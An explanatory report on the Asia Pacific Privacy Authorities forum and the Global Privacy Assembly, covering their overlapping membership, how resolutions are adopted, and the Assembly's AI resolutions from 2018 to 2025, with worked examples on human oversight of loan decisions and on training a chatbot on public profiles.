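# Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities and the Global Privacy Assembly's AI resolutions

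## The two bodies, their shared members and how a resolution is adopted

A privacy authority is a public regulator that supervises how companies and public bodies collect and use personal data. Many countries call it a data protection authority, while others call it a privacy or information commissioner. It typically hears complaints, investigates breaches of privacy law and advises its government. Its powers are largely limited to its own jurisdiction, but personal data crosses borders, so these regulators have built standing networks where they compare cases and sometimes agree on common positions.

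The Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities forum (APPA) is the network of privacy authorities from countries around the Pacific. The Global Privacy Assembly (GPA) is the worldwide network, and its members adopt resolutions, including several on artificial intelligence. APPA issues no resolutions, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Regional Associations of Data Protection Authorities* (2022). Any influence the region has on the GPA's AI resolutions therefore comes mainly through authorities that belong to both bodies.

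### Two separate bodies

APPA dates from 1992. Its members meet twice a year to report on new laws, investigations and public campaigns in their jurisdictions, and smaller working groups work on particular subjects between meetings. It had about twenty members when the California Privacy Protection Agency (2023) announced its admission. Fifteen of its members took part in the 64th forum in Macao on 24 and 25 November 2025, according to the Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities' *APPA 64 Communique* (2025). Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission has run the secretariat since July 2024 and chairs APPA's governance committee and technology working group.

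The Assembly is older and much larger. It first met in 1979 and was called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners until 2019. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Participation in the Assembly* page gives the membership as more than 130 authorities, while the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), a Washington think tank, counts over 140 from more than 90 countries. The difference between the number of authorities and the number of countries matters for voting, because federal states such as Australia and Canada each have several accredited regulators.

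The Assembly meets once a year. Its 48th conference took place in Brussels in the week of 16 November 2026, although members had earlier planned to meet in Dubai that December. A seven-seat Executive Committee manages business between meetings. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, has chaired it since autumn 2025, and the National Privacy Commission of the Philippines provides the secretariat. The Global Privacy Assembly's June *Newsletter* (2026) names both, and the Assembly's website still listed the Philippine commission as the secretariat in August.

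An authority in the Asia Pacific region can qualify for APPA through any one of four affiliations, which the Global Privacy Assembly's *Regional networks* page sets out:

- accreditation as a member of the Assembly;
- participation in the Cross-border Privacy Enforcement Arrangement of APEC, the economic forum of Pacific Rim governments;
- membership of the Global Privacy Enforcement Network, whose members run joint checks ("sweeps") of websites and apps;
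- participation in the Global Cooperation Arrangement for Privacy Enforcement, a newer counterpart of the APEC scheme that is open to regulators outside APEC.

Any of these makes an authority eligible for membership but does not admit it. California's agency still needed a vote of APPA's governance committee. An Asia Pacific regulator can also belong to APPA for years without joining the Assembly. Singapore's regulator did so, and had run APPA's secretariat for fourteen months before the Assembly accredited it.

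APPA and the Global Privacy Assembly are separate bodies. The Assembly's rules describe it as "an entity in its own right", and APPA picks its own members and secretariat. The clearest evidence is that the Assembly has listed APPA as an observer since 2021, with a term that runs to the closed session of 2027. APPA qualifies under a reciprocity rule, which admits organisations that have given the Assembly observer status. An observer may attend the closed session, the part of the annual meeting that adopts resolutions, but cannot vote or submit a draft.

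### Who belongs to both

Most APPA members are also members of the Assembly. The record of when they joined APPA is incomplete. Australia's national regulator was a member by 2008, when the consultancy Galexia described the forum in *Asia-Pacific Region at the Privacy Crossroads*. IAPP (2010), the professional association for privacy specialists, reported that APPA welcomed Mexico, the United States and Queensland at its Auckland meeting in December 2010. Japan became the nineteenth member in 2016, when IAPP's list of the other members included Canada, Hong Kong, Colombia, Singapore, Korea, Peru and several state and provincial commissions.

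In the table, "by" means the authority was already a member in the year given. "Voting member" means the authority that would normally cast its country's or territory's single vote.

| Authority | In APPA since | Status in the Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Australia (national) | by 2008 | Voting member, since 2002 |
| New South Wales | by 2016 | Member since 2002, under Australia's vote |
| Victoria | by 2016 | Member since 2002, under Australia's vote |
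| Queensland | 2010 | Member since 2021, under Australia's vote |
| New Zealand | by 2010 | Voting member |
| Canada (national) | by 2016 | Voting member; holds the chair |
| British Columbia | by 2017 | Member, under Canada's vote |
| Hong Kong | by 2016 | Voting member |
| Macao | by 2025 | Observer, since 2011 |
| Japan | 2016 | Voting member; formerly an observer |
| South Korea | by 2016 | Voting member; host in 2025 |
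| Philippines | by 2024 | Voting member; runs the secretariat |
| Singapore | by 2016 | Voting member, since September 2025 |
| Colombia | by 2016 | Voting member |
| Peru | by 2016 | Voting member |
| United States (Federal Trade Commission) | 2010 | Voting member, since 2010 |
| California | 2023 | Member since 2022, under the US vote |
| Mexico (INAI) | 2010 | None: Mexico abolished the authority in March 2025 |

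Membership is less clear in two cases. The Northern Territory's information commissioner, another Australian participant in APPA, gave up the Assembly membership it had held since 2003, so if it is still in APPA, it is there without being a member or observer of the Assembly. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert links Malaysia to APPA's November 2024 forum, but this does not establish that Malaysia is a member, because guests also attend these meetings.

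Singapore was the obvious exception until recently. Its commission attended the Assembly as an observer in several earlier years and became a member on 19 September 2025, under the Global Privacy Assembly's *Accreditation Resolution* (2025), so Brussels was the first annual meeting it entered as a member. Macao is still an exception, because the same resolution only renewed its Personal Data Protection Bureau's observer status, until the closed session of 2028. The bureau hosted an APPA meeting two months after the resolution, but it cannot co-sponsor or vote on Assembly texts.

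Mexico's position is the least settled. Its national authority, INAI, chaired the Assembly from 2021 and provided its secretariat. Constitutional reform then abolished INAI, and the government moved its data protection work into a ministry. The Assembly's members elected Bulgaria's data protection commission as interim chair on 24 March 2025, according to the Global Privacy Assembly. No Mexican national body was among the new members admitted in September 2025, and a ministry would have trouble meeting the Assembly's requirement of "appropriate autonomy and independence".

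Mexico still had members in the Assembly after INAI ceased to exist. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Accreditation Resolution* (2024) had admitted the transparency institutes of two Mexican states, Quintana Roo and Tamaulipas. A third, the institute of the State of Mexico, sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution adopted on Digital Education, Privacy and Personal Data Protection* (2025) six months after INAI's end. Under the voting rule, a country without a national authority can vote through its "most representative member", so one of these institutes could cast Mexico's vote as long as it exists and stays accredited. It is unclear whether anyone has taken INAI's place in APPA. A successor could in principle qualify for APPA membership through one of the enforcement networks, without going through the Assembly.

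The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is almost certainly a voting member of the Assembly, although Captain Compliance's *Global Privacy Assembly*, an article from a vendor of privacy software, describes it as an observer. According to *Live Coverage from Jerusalem*, a report by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, the commissioners turned down an American application in Madrid in 2009 and admitted the FTC in Jerusalem a year later, after deciding that it had enough authority and independence. When California's agency joined at the Istanbul meeting in 2022, JD Supra called it the second voting member from the United States, alongside the FTC. The Assembly's own observer list doesn't include the FTC, but it does include half a dozen other American bodies, among them the Department of Justice's privacy officer. The presence of so many American observers may explain the error.

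The two networks share office-holders as well as members. Canada's commissioner chairs the Assembly, and the Philippine commission runs its secretariat. Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission hosted the 2025 meeting in Seoul, where Singapore presented an update on APPA's work. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Member Welcome Kit* (2021) shows that Australia's commissioner earlier sat on the Executive Committee while Mexico held the chair.

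APPA does not nominate anyone to these posts. The closed session elects five of the seven committee members, and the past and next hosts fill the other two seats. The elected seats follow four regions (Africa and the Middle East, the Americas, Asia and Oceania, Europe), with at least one and at most two members from each where possible. APPA's members are split between regions, since Canada, Colombia, Peru and the United States would ordinarily count as the Americas. The chair has some procedural influence because he or she receives drafts, co-chairs the closed session with the host and breaks ties in the committee, but the chair's own data protection authority gets no extra vote on a resolution.

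### From draft to adopted text

The Global Privacy Assembly has routinely adopted resolutions since 2003, when it set a firm procedure for them, according to its *Adopted Resolutions* page. The current procedure comes from its *Rules and Procedures* (2024) and an amending text, the *Adopted Resolution on the GPA Rules & Procedures* (2024).

Any member or working group may submit a draft resolution. The authority that submits it is the sponsor, and at least four other members must co-sponsor it before the Assembly considers it. The co-sponsors must come, "insofar as possible", from different cultural, geographic and legal backgrounds. The members do not seem to enforce this minimum strictly, since the 2024 amending resolution has one sponsor, Mexico, and only three co-sponsors (Canada, Bulgaria and the United Kingdom).

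State and provincial regulators can sponsor and co-sponsor resolutions in their own right. Australia's national commissioner sponsored the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on the collection, use and disclosure of personal data* (2025), which concerns the training of AI models. The co-sponsors include New Zealand, Canada's national commissioner and the commissioner of Ontario, so Canada appears twice on the list, but it has only one vote. A long list of co-sponsors therefore shows fairly well who worked on a resolution, but it is a poor guide to how many countries supported it.

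The sponsor sends the draft to the chair and copies the host. Members then receive it and may propose changes. The deadline for drafts used to be eight weeks before the closed session. The 2024 amendment changed it to fourteen weeks, which for Brussels meant 10 August 2026. The secretariat's consolidated rulebook still gives the deadline as eight weeks, although its cover is dated 2 November 2024. The Executive Committee may still accept drafts "less than eight weeks" ahead in exceptional cases, but the new wording doesn't cover drafts sent between fourteen and eight weeks ahead.

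Only members and observers may attend the closed session, where the sponsor answers questions about the resolution and the members debate it. The members try to adopt it by consensus. If that fails, they vote, either in the room or, since 2024, electronically. Each country has one vote. If several regulators from a country attend, the national authority normally casts the vote and, under the rules, should consult the others first. So although California is a "full voting" member, the FTC normally casts the US vote when it is present. Regulators that belong to international organisations have no vote unless the Assembly gave them one on accreditation.

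A resolution passes with a majority of the votes cast, and abstentions do not count as votes cast. If ninety countries take part, with thirty voting in favour, twenty against and forty abstaining, the resolution passes with the support of a third of those present. The rules set a quorum for the Executive Committee but none for the closed session.

**Dissent and abstention.** Any member can ask for dissenting votes to appear in the minutes and in the adopted resolution. In 2025, the closed session postponed the accreditation of Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority after some members questioned its independence, and the published resolution ends with an objection to the delay from Morocco's authority. The Saudi authority became a member in April 2026, after a written procedure in which nobody objected. The rule on resolutions does not mention notes of abstention. An abstaining country, such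 as the United States in 2025, is left out of the vote count, and whether its position is made public depends on practice and on what it asks for.

Abstentions cannot block a resolution, however many there are, but they can block a statement that the Assembly issues between annual meetings. Members have at least seven days to comment on a draft statement and fourteen to abstain or opt out, and a footnote names those who do either. If they make up more than 10 per cent of the membership, the Assembly cannot issue the statement in its name.

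An adopted resolution is not binding. The Assembly has no legal personality, and its rules do not require members to carry out what they have voted for. The rules refer instead to "enduring guidance" and contributions to public debate. The sponsor must provide a contact point for a year to help with implementation, and the rules encourage members to tell the secretariat what they have done in their own jurisdictions. Since 2024 a subcommittee of the Executive Committee has also followed up with the main sponsors. There are no penalties at any of these stages. A resolution affects a company only if a regulator uses its content in guidance or in a case, under powers the regulator already has in national law.

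## The 2018 AI declaration and the working group it created

### From Marrakesh to Brussels

The Assembly's declaration on AI grew out of a discussion in Marrakesh two years earlier. The Assembly was then called the International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners (ICDPPC), and on 17 October 2016 its members spent most of the first day of their closed session on robotics and AI. John Edwards, then New Zealand's privacy commissioner and chair of the Executive Committee, led the session. According to the agenda, ICDPPC's *38th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2016), the topics were robots and the manipulation of trust, the duty to explain the results of deep learning, and discrimination by AI. None of the four resolutions on the next day's agenda dealt with AI.

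The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data, had prepared a background paper in which it argued that privacy authorities should start to develop a position on AI, even if some people thought it too early (EDPS, 2016). The EDPS added that a regulator gains little by looking inside an algorithm that has learned its own rules from data, because the logic may not translate into human terms. The regulator has to examine the training data and the learning process instead, and may even need to build a second AI model to check whether the first is fair. The speakers in Marrakesh similarly described machine learning as "unpredictability by design", as Edwards reported in the ICDPPC's *Communique on the 38th International Conference of Data Protection and Privacy Commissioners* (2016). This unpredictability makes it hard to hold anyone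 responsible for an automated decision.

European regulators seem to have done much of the published work over the next two years. In *What do we learn from Machine Learning?*, Giovanni Buttarelli credited the authorities of Norway, France, the United Kingdom and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein with research on AI in that period. But he gave these only as examples, and he headed the EDPS, which hosted the 2018 meeting in Brussels, so his list may understate the work of regulators elsewhere.

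According to the Global Privacy Assembly, 236 delegates from 76 countries attended the closed session in Brussels. On 23 October 2018 they adopted the ICDPPC's *Declaration on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which contains six principles. Each principle comes with several demands, and the table gives one demand per principle.

| Principle | One of its demands |
|---|---|
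| Fairness and respect for human rights | Organisations should not use data in ways incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it |
| Vigilance and accountability | Organisations should audit AI systems, monitor them continuously and assess their impact |
| Transparency and intelligibility | People should know when they are dealing directly with an AI system |
| Ethics by design | Developers should assess and document the expected effects on individuals and society at the start of a project |
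| Empowerment of the individual | People should have the right to refuse, or at least to challenge, a fully automated decision that significantly affects them |
| Reduction of unlawful bias | Organisations should take reasonable steps to keep the data behind automated decisions accurate, up to date and as complete as possible |

The demand under the fifth principle is a compromise between legal systems. EU law gives people a right not to be subject to certain fully automated decisions, but many other laws do not. The declaration therefore upholds that right "where applicable" and calls for a right to challenge the decision everywhere else. The right to challenge is weaker because a person can use it only after receiving the decision.

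The members also called for common international principles for governing AI, arguing that its development crosses borders and "may affect all humanity". They wanted governments, companies and civil society to take part, and they offered to work with competition and consumer regulators. They created a permanent working group of their own, but did not propose a treaty, an international regulator or a deadline.

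### The part of the Asia Pacific authorities

Three European authorities wrote the declaration: the French authority (CNIL), the EDPS and the Italian authority. Eight of the fourteen co-sponsors were also European. Four others belong or used to belong to APPA (Hong Kong, the Philippines, Canada's national commissioner and Mexico's INAI), and the remaining two were Argentina and Québec. Australia, New Zealand and the FTC were all members of the Assembly by then but did not co-sponsor, even though New Zealand's commissioner had chaired the discussion in Marrakesh. Their absence from the list does not mean that they opposed the text.

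The four co-sponsors were probably not presenting a position agreed in APPA. Only one of APPA's two forums in 2018, the 49th, held in San Francisco on 25 and 26 June, came early enough to influence the declaration. The 50th took place in Wellington six weeks after the vote in Brussels. Hong Kong's Privacy Commissioner for Personal Data (PCPD) attended both. *Strengthening External Connections*, a chapter of its annual report, records that the forums discussed data ethics and the effect of AI on privacy but mentions no joint position. The FTC, which hosted the San Francisco meeting, listed other topics for the open day, including connected devices and cross-border data flows.

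The day after that forum, APPA commissioners attended a workshop on "accountable AI" at Google's offices. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a corporate-membership think tank at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, organised the workshop. The regulators of Japan, Singapore and Hong Kong each presented their own initiatives, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth (2018). The record therefore shows input from individual authorities but not from APPA collectively.

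Hong Kong was the most active of them. Its commissioner published a study on data ethics at a side event in Brussels and then became a co-chair of the new working group. The commissioner's office was also running APPA's technology working group, so it could informally carry ideas between the two networks, but there is no sign that APPA gave it a mandate to do so.

### The public consultation

ICDPPC's summary of decisions (2018) shows that the members invited public comment only after they had adopted the declaration, so the comments could influence the group's later work but not the six principles. Seventeen submissions arrived by the deadline of 15 February 2019, eight of them from companies and trade associations. Hong Kong's commissioner summarised them for the group's first annual report, ICDPPC's *Working Group on Ethics and Data protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and remarked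 that none represented stakeholders from the Asia Pacific region. That is true only if the region is defined narrowly, because one submission came from eight Latin American organisations, including groups from Mexico, Peru and Colombia, countries whose privacy authorities all belonged to APPA.

DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include Google, Microsoft, Huawei and Samsung, welcomed the declaration but had three main objections. It set them out in DIGITALEUROPE's *Response to ICDPPC public consultation on Ethics and Data Protection* (2019):

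- Some AI systems use no personal data, so applying data protection principles to all of them overstates the problem.
- Systems differ in risk, and the same level of oversight for all of them would have unintended consequences.
- "Algorithmic transparency" is not useful if it means publishing the software code. Companies should instead explain how a model interacts with its input and its training data.

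The first objection has some merit. The declaration requires every AI system to remain consistent with its original purpose, whether or not it uses personal data, which extends a rule about data to the technology as a whole. The other two are weaker as criticisms of the text, which already allows safeguards "proportional to the type of system", at least for privacy by design, and calls for meaningful information without requiring anyone to publish code.

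DIGITALEUROPE also argued that developers may need sensitive data, such as race, to make a system fairer to minorities. Privacy regulators are wary of this argument because it can justify collecting more data about everyone. Under the working group's first plan, Italy was to lead an analysis of this risk, although the plan does not attribute the argument to any company or association.

There seems to have been no point-by-point reply. The summary ends by advising the group's members to "note the content" when they develop guidance. The Latin American organisations also received no direct answer to their request for stronger obligations. They had argued that individuals cannot be expected to understand such complex systems and that consent no longer protects them well.

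### How the working group works

The declaration tasked the AI working group with promoting the six principles among governments, developers, companies and users, preparing further guidance, and reporting regularly to the Assembly. The group started in early 2019 with the CNIL, the EDPS and Hong Kong's PCPD as co-chairs, and the EDPS has provided its secretariat since then.

Hong Kong has not co-chaired the working group continuously. Its privacy commissioner was still a co-chair in November 2020 (PCPD, 2020), but the Global Privacy Assembly's *Working Group on Ethics and Data Protection in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists only the French and EU authorities as co-chairs. Korea had joined them by the 2024 report of the same title, and Hong Kong had returned by July 2025, according to the 2025 report. Two of the four co-chairs are therefore now APPA members.

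The July 2025 report lists 38 member authorities besides the French and EU co-chairs. Eleven are in APPA, including Japan, New Zealand, Colombia and three Australian regulators. The Philippine commission, which co-sponsored the declaration, is not on the list. However, the list does not show which authorities do the group's work. It has not changed since 2023 and still includes Mexico's INAI, which has been abolished.

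The first work plan covered 2019 to 2021 and had ten items, most with a named authority in charge. Hong Kong and Canada took on a statement about human responsibility for AI systems, which became the 2020 resolution. Two items, on the environmental impact of AI and on global inequality, had nobody in charge, and some members doubted whether privacy regulators had the expertise for them. The pandemic then delayed much of the plan, and after the 2021 meeting the group concentrated on four items.

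Surveys of members have been one of the group's main tools. The British, German and Italian authorities ran one in 2022 on AI in employment. Many respondents saw the greatest risks in workplace monitoring and hiring, and often mentioned a lack of meaningful human intervention. The group used the results to draft a resolution on employment for 2023. The French and Korean authorities ran another in 2024, on generative AI. Only sixteen members of the group answered, and few of them had done specific work on the subject.

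The group seems to have more ideas than staff to work on them. In October 2024, two items on its plan, AI auditing and discrimination in insurance, had no privacy authority leading them. Nine months later they still had none, and the group moved them to its next plan. Hong Kong has proposed a checklist for organisations whose employees use generative AI, but in July 2025 it was still waiting for other authorities to co-author it.

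### The 2020 resolution on accountability

The Assembly adopted its resolution on accountability in AI in October 2020, on the 15th according to *42nd session* (2020), a page by the German federal regulator, BfDI. The PCPD correctly described the resolution as one it had sponsored, but the Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolution on Accountability in the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists Hong Kong, Colombia, Germany and the United Kingdom as main sponsors. Its thirteen co-sponsors include Australia, Canada, Mexico, New Zealand and the Philippines. Seven of the seventeen sponsoring authorities thus came from APPA, compared with four of seventeen in 2018, and this time two were main sponsors.

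The resolution urges organisations to "consider implementing" twelve measures. These include assessing the effect on human rights before developing or using a system, testing it for bias, keeping records, explaining automated decisions on request, and naming a person who can receive complaints and trigger human intervention. The members added that the measures should be appropriate to the risk. This is close to what DIGITALEUROPE had asked for, although the resolution does not refer to the consultation.

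The twelve measures came from a survey the group conducted in May and June 2020. Thirty-eight of the more than 130 members answered, and 68 per cent of those 38 had no laws or guidelines specifically on accountability in AI. Most respondents rated thirteen of the survey's fourteen proposed measures as important, but only about half did so for the other, personal liability of company directors.

Most respondents thought it important to hold organisations liable when an AI system fails through its design or operation, but liability is not among the resolution's twelve measures. Bitkom, a German trade association, had argued in the 2019 consultation that data protection professionals should not deal with liability. There is no evidence that this caused the omission. The sponsors may instead have judged that civil liability lay outside the powers of most privacy authorities.

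### The 2025 resolution on human oversight

The resolution on human oversight began as an item on the group's work plan. In 2024 Canada, supported by Mexico and Italy, took charge of the item, which covered what counts as meaningful human review of automated decisions. By the time Canada submitted the draft on the group's behalf, the subject had widened from review to oversight. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025) has thirteen co-sponsors, including three APPA members (British Columbia, Hong Kong and Korea). Mexico and Italy are not among the co-sponsors. Bermuda's regulator, PrivCom (2025), says it also co-sponsored the resolution, but the adopted text does not list it.

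The Future of Privacy Forum sees the 2025 resolutions as a move from general statements about AI to specific problems. One of these problems is that a company can claim that an employee oversees an AI system even if the employee approves whatever appears on the screen. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

The resolution distinguishes human oversight, which takes place throughout the decision-making process, from human review, which takes place after a decision. In a review, the affected person can ask somebody to reconsider the decision and can give their side. Review is one part of oversight, so offering only an appeal is not enough.

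Consider a nurse who moved to a new country a year ago and applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's AI system recommends a refusal because the nurse has a short credit history there, and a loan officer must decide whether to follow it. The resolution contains six considerations that affect whether the officer's oversight is meaningful:

- Agency: the officer can approve the loan against the recommendation without fear of being punished for it.
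- Clarity of role: the officer knows whether the task is to accept or reject the recommendation, or to treat it as one input among several.
- Knowledge and expertise: the officer understands lending and also knows that the system may be unreliable for people who have recently arrived.
- Resources: the officer has the relevant data and enough time. A target of 160 applications in an eight-hour day would leave three minutes for each. The officer may also need to call the nurse to ask about credit records abroad.
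- Timing and effectiveness: the officer looks at the case before the bank sends the refusal, while the nurse can still benefit from a different answer.
- Evaluation and accountability: the bank judges the officer on how carefully they checked the application, and not on whether the nurse later repays. The bank remains responsible for the decision.

If the officer confirms the refusal and the nurse appeals, a review begins, and the nurse can submit, for example, foreign bank statements. The review helps only if the bank has disclosed that it used an AI system, since otherwise the nurse may not know what to challenge.

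The resolution also suggests "secret shopping", in which an organisation such as a bank deliberately passes incorrect decisions to its oversight officers to see if they notice. Where a system makes too many decisions to check individually, as with instant online loans, the organisation should consider alternatives such as checking samples.

The members state that human oversight "will not be an adequate remedy" for an AI system with fundamental flaws. Suppose the bank trained its model on years of decisions in which it rarely lent to immigrants. A careful officer may approve the nurse's application, but the model will keep recommending refusals for similar applicants, and other officers will miss some of these errors. The bank would have to correct the model or stop using it. Records of the recommendations that officers overturn can help the bank find the pattern.

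The resolution is less precise about where meaningful oversight begins. It says that "some or all" of the six considerations may matter and sets no minimum, so a regulator could not use it as a pass-or-fail test. It could still have consequences where national law restricts fully automated decisions, because the members treat a decision as fully automated if the human oversight is not sufficient and meaningful. On that reading, a bank could not avoid the restriction by having an officer merely click "confirm".

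## The 2023 resolution on generative AI and the resolutions that followed

The 2018 declaration and the 2020 accountability resolution both predate the chatbots and image generators that reached the general public in 2022 and 2023. Members of the Global Privacy Assembly addressed these products at their meeting in Bermuda, where they adopted the *Resolution on Generative Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 20 October 2023, alongside a separate resolution on AI in employment.

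The EDPS sponsored the generative AI resolution, and nineteen others co-sponsored it. Five of them were APPA members at the time: Canada, Hong Kong, Japan, Korea and Mexico. Japan and Korea had not sponsored the 2018 or 2020 texts. Australia, New Zealand, Colombia and the Philippines had all backed the 2020 resolution but did not co-sponsor this one. CNIL's *45th Global Privacy Assembly* (2023) says that the French authority took part in the drafting. There is no similar record for the Asia Pacific co-sponsors, so it is unclear which passages, if any, came from them.

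The members were mainly concerned that companies were releasing generative AI to the public, "often with insufficient pre-deployment assessment", and collecting personal data from public sources indiscriminately and without legal authority. They also worried about children, automated decisions and the computing resources that large models use. They held that existing privacy laws apply to generative AI, even in countries still working on AI laws. The nine principles are therefore mostly old ones, with an explanation of how each applies to generative AI.

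### The nine principles

The principles are addressed to developers, who build a system, providers, who put it on the market, and deployers, who use it in their own services. Three of the principles (legal basis, data minimisation and individual rights) matter most for the example below. The other six contain these demands, among others:

- **Purpose:** Companies should use personal data only for specific and legitimate purposes, and not in ways that go beyond people's reasonable expectations.
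- **Accuracy:** They must take measures to filter false or misleading material out of their data. Developers must not make premature claims about how accurate their systems are.
- **Transparency:** They should document where their datasets come from and how they filtered them. If a system helps to make decisions about people, they must tell those people.
- **Security:** They must guard against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, and against model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from the model.
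- **Privacy by design:** They should assess the privacy risks at every stage of a system's life. A major change in what the system can do counts as a new stage.
- **Accountability:** They should give regulators technical documentation and allow outside auditors to test the system.

### A chatbot trained on public profiles

Suppose a developer copies two million public profiles from a professional networking site and uses them to train a general-purpose chatbot. One belongs to a physiotherapist, who names a clinic and mentions past depression in a post about returning to work.

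**Legal basis.** The first principle covers publicly accessible data, so the developer is not exempt even though the physiotherapist made the profile public. Where national law requires a legal basis, the developer must identify one at the outset for each activity: collecting the data, training and testing the model, handling users' conversations with the chatbot, and generating content. Users might consent to the use of their conversations when they open an account, but their consent does not cover the profile of the physiotherapist, who may never have used the chatbot.

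**Data minimisation.** The developer may train on personal data only if the chatbot's purpose requires it, and only after a privacy impact assessment. A general chatbot may need examples of how people write about their work, but it hardly needs this person's name, clinic and medical history. The developer could remove those details or use other text. The members want this limit because a model can reproduce its training data, so the chatbot might reveal the depression to a stranger who asks about the physiotherapist.

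The word "required" is hard to apply here. A model may improve slightly with almost any additional text, so a developer could argue that it needs every profile. The resolution contains no test for when a small improvement justifies using personal data.

The developer must inform the physiotherapist about the collection and use of the profile. The resolution also lists rights to see the data, correct it, have it erased and avoid significant automated decisions, but only "where provided by law". The developer can easily delete the profile from the dataset, but the trained model may still reproduce parts of it. The members asked for "appropriate technical and organisational measures" but did not settle whether the developer has to retrain the model or may simply block certain answers.

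Because of the reservation about national law, the physiotherapist's ability to have the profile erased depends on where they live. If their country has a right to erasure, the developer must respond to the request. A colleague in a country without that right cannot rely on the resolution to demand the same, even though the developer used both profiles in the same way. The phrase "where required under relevant legislation" also makes the duty to identify a legal basis depend on national law.

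Such reservations allow more than a hundred regulators with different laws to adopt one text. There is no evidence that Asia Pacific authorities asked for them. The 2018 declaration, which three European authorities wrote, already had a comparable reservation about automated decisions.

National rules can also change after a regulator has backed a resolution. In July 2026, Korea's privacy commission presented a government plan for 2027 to 2029 that would widen the use of personal data for AI training and tie regulation more closely to risk (서, 2026, *개보위, AI 시대 개인정보 청사진 공개…위험비례 규제로 전환*). Korea co-sponsored the 2023 resolution, and the plan does not necessarily contradict it. If Korean law came to permit training the chatbot on these profiles, the developer could have a legal basis in Korea that it lacked elsewhere, but it would still have to satisfy the other principles.

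### The commitments and their follow-up

The members committed to enforcing privacy law against generative AI and to sharing developments through the AI working group. They also called on each other to coordinate enforcement. If a chatbot were available in thirty countries, for instance, a few regulators could examine the model together and share their findings with the others. The resolution sets no deadline or division of labour for this coordination.

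The members resolved only to "consider" presenting an interim report on the working group's activities at the 2024 meeting, and to consider further policy documents or resolutions for 2025. CNIL was more definite in November 2023, when it wrote that members would receive a report on the group's work "shortly".

The Assembly does not seem to have published a separate interim report. The closest equivalent is probably the working group's 2024 survey on generative AI. The Assembly's list of adopted resolutions includes none specifically on AI for 2024, when the members dealt with surveillance, neurotechnology and data flows, among other subjects. The further resolutions came in 2025, when the members adopted one on training data and another on human oversight. In the first, they expressly recalled their 2023 commitment to enforcement.

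### The 2025 resolution on training data

Australia's national commissioner, an APPA member, sponsored the resolution on training data. Four of the fifteen co-sponsors were also in APPA (New Zealand, Canada, the Philippines and Hong Kong). Japan and Korea, which had backed the 2023 resolution, did not co-sponsor this one, although Korea hosted the meeting. The Assembly adopted it on 19 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Global Privacy Assembly adopted Resolution on collection, use and disclosure*.

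The resolution is narrower than its predecessor and focuses on the personal data that developers use to pre-train a model on a large general dataset, train it further and fine-tune it for particular tasks. Its eight principles largely repeat those of 2023, but several are more specific and would affect the chatbot's developer in four ways.

First, the Global Privacy Assembly stated that public availability "does not automatically imply a lawful basis", and that the assessment must take account of people's reasonable expectations of privacy. The physiotherapist presumably expected recruiters and colleagues to read the profile, but it is much less obvious that they expected a company to copy it into a training set.

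Second, the developer should consider whether it can train the model without personal data. If not, it should consider ways to reduce the amount, such as anonymisation or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The resolution also deals more fully with reuse. The networking site, for example, obtained its users' profiles lawfully, but for networking. If the site itself decides to train a chatbot on them, the new use must be compatible with that purpose, or the users must consent, or a law must authorise it. Even then, the site needs a lawful basis and must respect what its users reasonably expect.

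Finally, the members expanded the list of rights to include a right to object. The physiotherapist could ask the developer to stop using the profile without showing that anything in it is wrong. But this right, too, applies only "where provided by law", so the physiotherapist and the colleague abroad still have different rights.

The members noted "with concern" the practice of distilling data from AI models without an appropriate legal basis. They did not define distillation, which in machine learning usually means training one model on the outputs of another. In the example, a second company could send the chatbot millions of questions and use the answers to train a cheaper competitor. If some answers contain details about the physiotherapist, the second company would get them without ever visiting the networking site. The physiotherapist would have trouble finding out about this company,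 let alone asking it to erase the details.

The concern appears only in the preamble, and none of the eight principles mentions distillation by name. The closest is the security principle, under which developers should have safeguards to prevent and detect attempts to extract or reconstruct personal data from a trained model. This duty falls on the first developer. The second company would have to comply with the general principles, including the one on legal basis, because it is also collecting personal data to train a model.

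The 2025 resolution is less strict than the 2023 resolution in some respects. In 2023, an impact assessment was a condition for any use of personal data in training. In the 2025 resolution, it is one example of how a company can demonstrate compliance, and it is mentioned in connection with high-risk projects. The 2025 resolution also omits the call for external audits and the demand to reduce energy consumption. However, the members did not withdraw the 2023 resolution, so its stricter demands presumably still stand.

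They also resolved to coordinate enforcement so that regulators apply "a consistent standard" to AI training. This goal is more ambitious than the 2023 wording, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the resolution contains no specific proposals for shared terminology. Two regulators could agree that "reasonable expectations" matter and still reach opposite conclusions about the physiotherapist's profile.

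### The American abstentions

The last sentence of the training data resolution records that the FTC, an APPA member, abstained. The FTC also abstained on the human oversight resolution. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, which describes the adoption of the resolutions as "quasi-unanimous", no other abstentions appear in the public documents of the 2025 meeting.

The FTC does not seem to have published its reasons. It may have objected to the description of privacy as a fundamental human right, but the 2023 resolution contains the same description and has no note of an American abstention. Or it may have objected to a new passage in which the members insisted that "economic or political imperatives" to speed up AI must not come at the expense of privacy law. An agency of a government that wanted faster AI development might have found this difficult to support. Both explanations are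 guesses, and the second would not explain the abstention on human oversight.

The abstentions didn't affect the outcome, but they show that APPA's members don't act as a bloc in the Assembly. They may also matter for enforcement, because many of the largest AI developers are American and the FTC is the federal regulator best placed to join a coordinated investigation.

### Brussels, 2026

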